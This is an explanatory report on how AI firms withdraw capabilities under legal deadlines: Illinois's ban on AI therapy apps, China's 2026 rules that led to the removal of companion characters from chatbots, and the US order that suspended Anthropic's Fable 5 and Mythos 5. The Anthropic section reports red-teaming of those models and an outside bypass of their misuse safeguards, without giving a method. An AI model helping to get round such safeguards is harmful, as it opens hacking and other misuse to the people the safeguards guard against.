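# How AI firms respond when a deadline forces them to withdraw a capability

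## What counts as withdrawing an AI capability by a deadline

Governments sometimes set a date by which AI companies must stop offering a capability. In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy by chatbot. By November 2026 Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada had all banned therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut foreign nationals off from its two most advanced systems. The bans and duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act take effect on a series of dates.

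When such a deadline arrives, some firms switch the capability off. Some switch it off in one state but leave it running in a neighboring one, or remove it for children but keep it for adults. Others change little besides the name, or carry on as before. News reports tend to call most of these responses "pulling" a product or "complying", terms too coarse to show whether the rule worked.

### What a firm can take away

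A capability is anything an AI product can do for its users, from a single feature to everything a model offers. A firm can remove one feature, such as voice calls with a chatbot character, and leave the rest of the product alone. It can also remove a whole model, the trained system that produces the answers. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept its other models running (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Or a firm can keep the feature and the model but cut off some users, such as everyone in Illinois or everyone under 18.

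Withdrawing a capability can also mean deleting what users have stored, such as their past conversations. But a firm can end access without deleting that data. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, so switching the model off did not in itself delete the logs. The App Store listing for Earkick, a mental health chatbot app, states that it keeps everything on users' own devices or in Apple's iCloud. If so, closing the service would leave those records in place.

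Most AI products use hosted models, which run on computers belonging to the provider or a cloud firm. The user's phone sends each message to a server, which processes it and passes it to a model. The firm can withdraw a capability by changing what that server does. It can turn off a setting, called a feature flag, that the software checks at every request, and the feature can disappear for everybody within minutes without an app update. The firm can also change the routing, so that a request for one model returns an error or goes to a different model. Or the server can check the account first and refuse anyone whose billing address, stated age or network address puts them in a restricted group. These account checks are only reliable if the information is accurate. A network address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise by relaying traffic through another place, and users can enter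 a false age.

All this works well for a distinct feature, such as a button that edits photographs. But engineers can't separate the ability to talk to somebody about their depression from the rest of a general language model. To withdraw it, a firm has to train the model to decline such conversations or filter them out, and both methods let some through. That may be one reason why a firm facing a rule about a kind of conversation would rather block access from a whole state than try to change its product.

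None of these switches exists for released copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can take down the download page, but copies on other people's machines keep working because they don't rely on the developer's servers. A rough parallel outside AI is Apple's removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, from its App Store. People who had already installed the app could still use it (Allyn, 2025), though its developer could no longer send them updates.

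### Where the date comes from

The most common deadline is the date a law takes effect. Firms usually know this date well ahead and can use the time to build an age check or lobby for a postponement, which is a change in the law or order that moves the date. A law can also take effect as soon as it is enacted, as the Illinois therapy ban did on 1 August 2025, although any firm following the bill could have seen it coming.

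An order with immediate effect gives a firm no such leeway, so it can use only the access controls it already has. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the same day that it was removing access. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

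A deadline can also be a date that a firm agrees with a regulator or sets for itself under pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies about harm to children and teenagers. Such an inquiry sets no deadline, but it gives a company good reason to announce one. These cases are hard to use as evidence about the effect of rules, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision came from fear of the regulator and how much from ordinary business reasons.

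Some firms withdraw a capability partly because of regulation, but without a deadline forcing them to. Woebot Health, for example, closed its early therapy chatbot, which had hundreds of thousands of users, in mid-2025. According to ClearHealthCosts (2026), its founder attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration.

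### Telling the responses apart

In everyday use, withdrawing an AI capability means ending access that users already had. The EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and classes disabling a system that organisations already use as a "recall". The version of *Article 3* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes the 2026 amendments, has the same two definitions. Withdrawing a chatbot in the everyday sense is therefore closer to a recall in EU law. The everyday sense is more useful for judging firms because it depends on whether anyone lost access.

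A firm withholds a launch when it does not offer a new capability in a place where it could have released it. Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice drawing on patients' records, in the United States in January 2026, but kept it out of the UK and the EU until it had worked through further compliance measures. A firm that withholds a launch forgoes revenue it has never had and disappoints people who do not yet rely on the product. It gives up much less than a firm that withdraws a capability, so the two decisions are not equal signs of willingness to withdraw one.

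Geofencing makes a capability unavailable in one territory while it stays available elsewhere. A block that cuts off existing users is a withdrawal limited by place, and a block in force from the first day is a withheld launch. Firms have reason to geofence within the United States because state laws differ. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026), so the same product can be legal there and illegal in Nevada. An age restriction removes a capability for users whom the firm judges to be minors, while adults keep it.

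Over-compliance means withdrawing more than the rule requires, or from more people. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals and did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless switched the two models off for every customer. The term is not a criticism, since a firm that cannot tell by the end of the day which of its customers are foreign may have no narrower option.

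Substitution is easy to mistake for withdrawal because both remove a capability from a product. In a substitution, however, the firm steers users to another of its products that does much the same. A fair test is whether the same person can easily get much the same thing from the same company the day after the deadline. If they have to go to a competitor, the firm has withdrawn the capability, even though it is still on the market.

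A firm relabels a capability when it keeps the capability but changes the description so that the rule seems not to apply. Distinguishing this from a real change requires comparing what the product did before and after, not what the website calls it. This is harder when the rule itself governs descriptions. If a law forbids advertising a chatbot as a therapist, deleting the word "therapist" is part of complying with the law.

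Retention means continuing to offer a prohibited capability after the deadline. Delay looks the same from outside, but a firm that continues because the legislature has postponed the date is within the law. If the date has not changed and the firm stops three weeks late, it retained the capability for three weeks and then withdrew it. A firm that continues while saying it is waiting for legal clarity is also retaining the capability, provided the rule covers it, which the firm often disputes.

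### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, forbids any individual, corporation or entity to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Violators face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, after a hearing. The state's professional licensing department acts on complaints, and its secretary, Mario Treto Jr., said he would go by "the letter of the law", according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as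 some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*.

The law's wording gives little guidance on chatbots. The verb "improve" on its own would cover any meditation app. The self-help exemption presumably excludes those apps. The definition is based on what a service does, but the exemption depends partly on what the seller says it is, so a chatbot for anxious people could be either covered or exempt.

It is even somewhat unclear whether the Act covers consumer apps. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026), a comparison of four states, classes Illinois among those that regulate clinicians' use of AI but not the tools people use outside the clinic. That is hard to reconcile with section 20, which names corporations and internet-based AI, or with the announcement by IDFPR, the licensing department, that the Act prohibits "anyone" from using AI for therapeutic decisions. The statute's wording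 deserves more weight than Aldhalimi's classification. Still, if a specialist can read the Act as Aldhalimi does, firms have some basis for calling it unclear.

Ash is the easiest of the apps to classify. The New York company Slingshot AI launched it publicly in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy". Within a week of the Act taking effect, people in Illinois could no longer set up a profile. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) quotes the pop-up they saw: "we've decided not to operate in Illinois." By late September, a message was urging users to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" that it said had banned apps like Ash and left general chatbots free to do harm, according to Shastri's Associated Press report, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (2025).

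This is geofencing, and it was done quickly. It is less clear that it is also a withdrawal, because both reports describe what people saw when they downloaded the app or signed up, and neither establishes that existing users lost their accounts. Given how Ash was advertised, it does not look like over-compliance unless Aldhalimi's reading of the Act is right. It is not substitution either, because the firm directed its users to the legislature and not to another product.

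Earkick did not limit access in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told the Associated Press that much about the law was still "very muddy". The company at first avoided calling its panda chatbot a therapist, but adopted the word after users began writing it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 it dropped the therapy and medical terms again, changing "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), the same report as published by The Star on 29 September, places that change about seven weeks after the law took effect.

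This appears to be relabelling, since nothing in the report suggests that the panda began to behave differently. An undated copy of the App Store listing calls the product a "Self Care AI Coach" and says it does not provide diagnosis or treatment advice. But the listing also offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and promises to cut anxiety by up to 50%, which makes the app hard to describe as anything but a service to improve mental health. Frederic Reamer, a social work professor who serves as an expert witness in AI cases, told ClearHealthCosts that states like Illinois would look at what such an app does and would not care about its euphemisms. Reamer is not a lawyer, and he was predicting what regulators would do, not reporting a ruling.

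The Act bans advertising therapy as well as providing it, and Earkick went some way towards complying with the advertising ban by dropping "counselor". The edit may also have brought the app closer to the self-help exemption. It is best classified as a real change in the advertising and a relabelling of the service. If the Act covered Earkick all along, the company's conduct in the weeks before the edit counts as retention of the capability.

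Other app makers told the Associated Press that they would change nothing until the law was clearer. This counts as retention if the law covers their apps and as no response at all if it doesn't, and no source shows that a court or the licensing department has settled which is true. The makers of general chatbots such as ChatGPT had no response to classify. Many people use these chatbots for therapy, but their makers do not market them for it, and Shastri notes that many of the state laws leave them out. Ash's complaint on this point has some merit, because an Illinois user who could not sign up for Ash could have a very similar conversation with a general chatbot.

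The hardest case to classify came in April 2026, when Earkick disappeared from the App Store. Late that month Youper, a similar app with a reported three million users, disappeared from both Apple's and Google's stores. *AI Mental Health Apps*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reports that neither firm gave users notice or a public explanation. The group was testing both apps at the time, and Youper disappeared shortly after the group sent the companies its preliminary findings. Nothing connects either disappearance to the Illinois Act, which was then eight months old, and leaving a store does not by itself cut off people who have the app installed. The disappearances alone should therefore not count as compliance.

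The Illinois law raises the questions of whether a government can enforce a withdrawal and whether firms would accept one for the sake of safety. Ash stopped taking Illinois users within days, but Earkick stayed on with new wording, and the law professor Sara Gerke, in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, doubts that a maximum penalty of $10,000 will deter companies. Ash is poor evidence that firms would accept a withdrawal for safety, since it told its users that the law was wrong even as it obeyed. Yara AI is better, though limited, evidence. It shut down its mental health chatbot in 2025, and its co-founder Joe Braidwood said that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out to it, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). A firm with far more to lose might not do the same.

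## Switching a companion feature off for every user

The Illinois law mainly tested start-ups. In the summer of 2026, three of China's largest technology companies, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, removed the same feature from their general chatbots within about two weeks of each other, for adults as well as children. The feature let users build a character with its own name, personality and way of talking, and talk to it for months or years. Users had built tutors, office assistants and boyfriends. Chinese companies call these characters "agents", though they have little in common with the software agents that carry out tasks.

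China's first regulation of companion services, which are chatbots built for a lasting personal or emotional relationship with the user, took effect on 15 July 2026. It restricts these services but does not ban them for adults, so the companies that switched the feature off for every user went further than the law required.

Earlier problems with companion apps in China concerned what the characters said. MiniMax, an AI developer, removed its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 over pornographic content. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with companions they created, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over suggestive content that harmed minors. The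 2026 regulation is broader because it treats emotional dependence as a risk in itself, whatever the chatbot says, as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* points out.

### What the Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, giving companies about three months to prepare. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction (article 2). This includes care, companionship and emotional support through text, pictures, sound or video.

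Article 2 does not define "sustained" as a number of days or messages. It exempts customer service, question answering, office assistants, teaching and research, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper could therefore lose its exemption because a lonely pupil confides in it every evening, even though the company never designed it for that. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions need work and that the Measures leave it unclear which companies they regulate. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks it unlikely that the Measures reach providers based abroad.

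Much of article 8 repeats familiar Chinese content rules on state security, pornography, gambling and the encouragement of suicide. Two of its prohibitions are specific to relationships. A provider may not indulge users so far that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer, and it may not psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests. An adult in China can still legally have a virtual girlfriend, but under article 10 a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The provider must also be able to warn users about over-dependence and protect their mental health.

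The rules for minors are stricter. Article 14 bars providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or virtual relative, and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other human-like service. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and move them into a restricted mode with time limits and parental controls.

Providers have other duties toward users of every age. They must collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact, and get in touch with that person if the user appears to be at risk of suicide. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

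Under article 22, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and file it with the provincial regulator when it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one. A major technical change, a risk to the public interest, or reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users also triggers the duty. The assessment includes training data, the handling of users in crisis, how long people use the service and users' ages. Just Security notes that it has no separate heading for emotional dependence, although dependence is the main new concern of the rules. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

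A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order the service to stop, and for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, either would cost far more than the fine.

### What the companies removed, and when

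Tencent acted first, removing the user-built characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Sixth Tone and Just Security both report this date, but neither covers how much notice users had or what happened to their conversations.

Alibaba removed the feature from its chatbot Qwen in stages. By 1 July users could no longer create new characters, according to a technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *千问功能重大调整，不再支持用户创建智能体* (2026). On 4 July Alibaba announced that human-like characters and all user-built ones would go offline on 10 July, IT之家 reported the same day in *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026). People with a Qwen companion therefore had six days before it went offline. Alibaba said in a second notice that the rest of Qwen's agent service would go offline on 15 July. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 covers both notices in *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). Some accounts, including Sixth Tone's,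 say Qwen dropped its companions on 15 July, but they have probably merged the two dates.

ByteDance gave users of Doubao, China's most widely used chatbot, twelve days' notice that it would shut down the chatbot's agents. It announced the 15 July shutdown on the evening of 3 July, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026).

In the English-language report *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, Lv (2026) wrote that both companies had released their notices on 3 June, which would have given users six weeks. The same reporter's Chinese article, 吕 (2026), *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, dates the notices to 3 July, so the June date is almost certainly a slip in the English version. The sources still differ by one day on Qwen's notice. 吕 dates it to 3 July, but The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite*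 (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts Doubao's notice on the Friday (3 July) and Qwen's on the Saturday (4 July).

The two companies also treated stored conversations differently. Doubao users could still read and save their old chats until 15 October. After that, ByteDance would deal with the data under its privacy policy, and nobody could view or recover it in the app. Qwen users lost access at the shutdown, and Alibaba said it would then delete the data as the law required.

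Alibaba had added an export button for conversations to the latest version of the Qwen app and published instructions for using it. Article 16 of the Measures also requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* therefore overstates when it claims that Qwen gave its users nothing and that the Measures give people no right to take their data with them. Users still had no way to move a character, with everything it had accumulated about them, into another product, and article 16 does not mention this.

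The Measures also require providers to notify users before ending a service, but set no minimum notice period. Neither this duty nor article 16 was in force when Tencent and Alibaba removed their companions, on 30 June and 10 July. ByteDance switched off its companion feature on the day the rules took effect and offered the longest access to old chats, though this may be a coincidence.

### Withdrawal or substitution

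ByteDance mostly offered users a substitute. Its notice directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app devoted to companion characters, where they could create a new character and talk to it. Coze, ByteDance's platform for building agents, also still allowed human-like characters, according to 吕.

Users could not take their existing characters with them. Sixth Tone described the three months to 15 October as a period for migrating data to Maoxiang, but the notice, as IT之家 reported it, only offered users the option of creating new characters there. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) later explained that the two apps' servers are not connected. Doubao users could create a new companion on Maoxiang within minutes, but it could at best imitate the one they already had.

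Maoxiang is also far smaller than Doubao. It had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak of more than 6 million, while Doubao had 382 million in May, according to The Next Web. Having to find and install a separate app probably deters casual users, including some children. That would be a benefit of the move, even though ByteDance still offers the capability.

It is doubtful how well Maoxiang protects the children who do arrive. Chinese media reported that the app already had its own review and anti-addiction system. Just Security compared this with Maoxiang's privacy policy, last updated on 15 July, and found the policy looser. Under the policy, the company "may" ask for proof of age, and the minor mode starts when users declare themselves under age or when they or a guardian switch it on. That mode removes virtual partners, leaving only four characters, all teachers or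 study helpers, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's phone or identity number. Maoxiang may check more than its policy commits it to. If it doesn't, ByteDance has removed companions from adults on Doubao while leaving a way for children to find them on Maoxiang.

Alibaba's response looks more like plain withdrawal. In its notices, Alibaba explained how to save old conversations but did not direct users to another companion product. Tencent's response looks similar, although there is less evidence about Yuanbao. Tencent still ran Yuanqi, a platform for building and publishing agents, but nothing suggests that it sent Yuanbao's users there.

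ByteDance and Alibaba both removed more than the Measures required. They could have kept virtual partners for adults, with the required warnings and filings, and removed them only for minors, much as OpenAI restricts romantic role-play for ChatGPT users it judges to be under 18. They also removed tutors and work assistants that Doubao and Qwen users had built with the same tool as the virtual partners, although article 2 exempts tutoring and office work that involve no sustained emotional interaction.

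In another respect, they removed less than it seems. A Doubao character consisted of a stored description that set its identity and tone, and a separate memory of its conversations. Deleting both removes the continuity that made the character feel like the same person each day, but the underlying model can still talk affectionately, and a general assistant can still become a confidant for someone who treats it as one. Just Security calls this the harder case, and the Measures offer no clear way to classify it.

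Other companion services kept running. Sixth Tone reported that several received an influx of people from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks before use, which suggests that the rules changed some of the surviving services. NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July, but a day earlier the games studio miHoYo had released an AI companion on the games store Steam, a Shanghai piano student who answers letters. More than 100,000 people downloaded it within a day, according to The Next Web. Just Security raised the concern that if users move to small apps that are slow to comply, regulators will again be looking for harm after it has happened.

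### Why the companies removed the whole feature

ByteDance attributed the shutdown to "product function adjustments", and Alibaba to upgrades and maintenance. Neither blamed the new rules. Lv reported in English that both companies cited regulatory uncertainty, which does not match the wording of the notices. The Measures almost certainly played a part, since three competitors removed the same feature in the same fortnight and Doubao's closed on the day the rules took effect. Chinese state media also described the shutdowns as compliance, according to The Next Web.

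Legal uncertainty is one explanation for why the companies withdrew the feature instead of adapting it. Article 3 of the Measures provides for supervision graded by type and level of service, but regulators had not published the standards by early July, as 吕 reported. A company therefore could not tell which grade each of its users' characters would fall into. *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), by the policy research firm Trivium China, reports that Alibaba was taking the feature down until it could work out how to comply, and that ByteDance followed for the same reason.

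ByteDance said in 2024 that Doubao users had built more than 8 million characters, when the app had 26 million monthly users. Its audience has since grown almost fifteenfold, but the company has not published a newer count of characters. Industry analysts told 吕 that a general chatbot with so many characters for so many purposes could not review them all to the standard regulators expected. Regulators had already shown that they would hold platforms responsible for what they hosted. On 26 June the Shanghai internet authority announced that a campaign there had removed more than 14,000 illegal agents, including some for gambling and some that digitally undressed people in photographs. It had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming Measures, 每日经济新闻 reported.

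The other explanation is that the feature was worth little to a general assistant. Casual chat with a character produces frequent short requests that use a lot of computing power and bring in almost no revenue. 鲍 (2026) makes this argument in *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* and connects it to Alibaba's plans for Qwen. In June the company had opened the app to outside businesses, and Luckin Coffee, KFC and China Eastern Airlines were among the first to test services there. A customer who orders coffee through the chatbot is presumably worth more to Alibaba than one who only chats with it.

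The evidence for this second account is weaker than the number of articles repeating it suggests. 鲍 uses nearly the same phrases as the report that 凤凰网科技 had relayed three days earlier, so they are probably the same analysis. Neither gives figures for the feature's cost or revenue. Tencent's later conduct supports the account a little. On 8 October it announced that Yuanqi would close on 9 November because of a "business adjustment" (杨, 2026, *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用*). Yuanqi's agents also answered customers on companies' own accounts, a use that the Measures largely exempt, so the companion rules are a poor explanation for that closure. Tencent may have been losing interest in user-built agents.

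ByteDance's decision to keep Maoxiang open is the best evidence for judging between the two explanations. Uncertainty about the law can't fully explain the withdrawal from Doubao, because the same law applies to Maoxiang, whose entire business is the kind of relationship the law regulates. Low value can't fully explain it either, since idle chat cost no more in July than in May. Both explanations could be partly right if ByteDance weighed how much it could lose on each product. On Doubao, a feature that earned little could have exposed an app with 382 million users to a suspension of new registrations or removal from app stores. On Maoxiang, which sells a subscription at 25 yuan a month, companion chat is the product, and a penalty would affect only a few million people. Analysts quoted by Lv expected other companies to move risky companion features into standalone apps too.

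On this reading, the rules determined when the companies withdrew the feature, and its low value made removing it an easier choice than fixing it. This is an inference, because none of the three companies has publicly explained its reasoning. If it is right, the case is only modest evidence that large firms will give up a capability under pressure, because although the companies acted quickly and almost together, their main products could do without the feature.

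### What users lost and what others gained

For some users the loss was severe. Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, also surnamed Li and possibly the same person, who had modelled her Doubao companion on a video game character and at first talked to it for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt". She understood the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but objected to how abruptly it came.

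Another user, surnamed Chen, had built a character from her former boyfriend's background, habits of speech and recorded voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. After the shutdown she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform. Neither felt the same, and she would pay to have the original character back. But she also told Sixth Tone that the chatting had become an addiction and had made her cling to the past when she needed to move on, which is the dependence that article 8 describes.

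Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that users who lose a companion this way grieve without anyone recognising it as grief. She thinks companies should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. 吕 reported that users proposed milder alternatives to a shutdown, such as identity checks or a paid version. Some uninstalled the apps in protest, and others urged people to call the authorities and the companies.

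The number of users who felt such losses is unknown. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has disclosed how many people kept a companion, and the published accounts describe a handful of individuals, whom reporters presumably sought out because they were upset. Evidence that companion apps benefit users is also limited. In a survey of 612 users in mainland China, described by The Next Web, people who used the apps more often were more attached to them, and the more attached users reported less loneliness and greater wellbeing. But the researchers questioned users only once and relied on self-reports, so the survey can't establish that the apps made anyone less lonely.

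The gains are harder to document. Just Security reports that some parents who had worried about their young children's use of companions said they were relieved. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces, in which more than 20% tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. Those figures suggest why parents were worried, but they predate the shutdown and so don't measure its effects.

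When the rules came out, an official of the Cyberspace Administration said they were meant to protect minors' mental wellbeing and personal data, but acknowledged the value of human-like AI in education and care for the elderly, CGTN (2026) reported. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, fears that dependence on companions weakens people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships, according to Sixth Tone. According to the ABC News report, many Chinese people suspect the government of another motive, getting young women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends. The Measures do not mention birth rates, and article 6 encourages companion services for the elderly.

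No published study has compared users' wellbeing, or children's exposure to virtual partners, before and after 15 July. Such a study would have to track people after they left Doubao and Qwen, because those who moved to Maoxiang or a smaller app may be talking to a companion as much as before.

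## Withdrawing a whole model: the US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Chinese companies had about three months to prepare, and their main products could work without the feature they removed. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic no time to prepare, and the company had to switch off the most capable models it sold. The Commerce Department used export control laws, which let it require firms to get a licence before passing sensitive goods or know-how to foreigners. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of those laws against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

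### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic had presented an earlier Mythos model in April but argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only a handful of partners could use it, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released a version for everybody on 9 June, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

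In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Anthropic says it had in any case worked with the US government, the British government's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

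Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported that its researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, according to Fortune (2026).

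Officials first tried, without success, to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that this effort lasted around 24 hours and lists Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, among those involved. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic therefore shut the model down less than five hours after the letter legally required it to.

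### What the letter required

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been nearly as broad as this one.

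Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Export law applies to such people even inside the country, because giving them controlled technology there counts as sending it to their home country, which is called a "deemed export". The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to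 fix the problem that worried the government.

Lutnick's letter restricted access by both location and nationality. A firm can estimate a user's location from the network address, but it cannot determine nationality from the traffic. Under the letter, a permanent resident in Chicago could keep using Fable 5, but a French student at the next desk could not. Anthropic described the order purely in terms of nationality, which would have left an American in Paris with access, but the letter's phrase "any destination worldwide" on its face covers that user too. Geofencing the models to the United States would therefore have been necessary, but it would not have blocked users like the French student.

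### Whether a narrower shutdown was possible

The shutdown counts as over-compliance because Americans at home lost the models too. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

This is easy to believe, because a consumer account typically has an email address and a payment card attached to it, and neither proves citizenship. Business customers are even harder to check because many connect their own software to the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that the controls could reach internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passed requests to Fable 5. A request from an American company's server might come from an employee in Toronto or a contractor in Texas on a work visa, and Anthropic would see the same customer either way.

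In principle, Anthropic could have kept the models running for organisations able to certify that everyone with access was a US citizen or permanent resident. But it probably could not have drawn up a list of them in the few hours left after 5:21 that evening, with criminal penalties for a mistake. When Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, he also exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This suggests that even a list would not have been enough, presumably because separating employees by nationality was impractical even inside a few known organisations.

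The full shutdown was probably the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that night. Keeping it in place for several months would have been harder to defend, because by then Anthropic could have built an identity check and restored access for verified American users. The controls ended too soon to know whether it would have done so.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no evidence for this risk. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller public account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the weakness, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.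 By his account, the government issued the order reluctantly and as a last resort.

Anthropic answered that the reported bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, several older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also objected to the process because the government had given it only verbal evidence and the letter gave no details.

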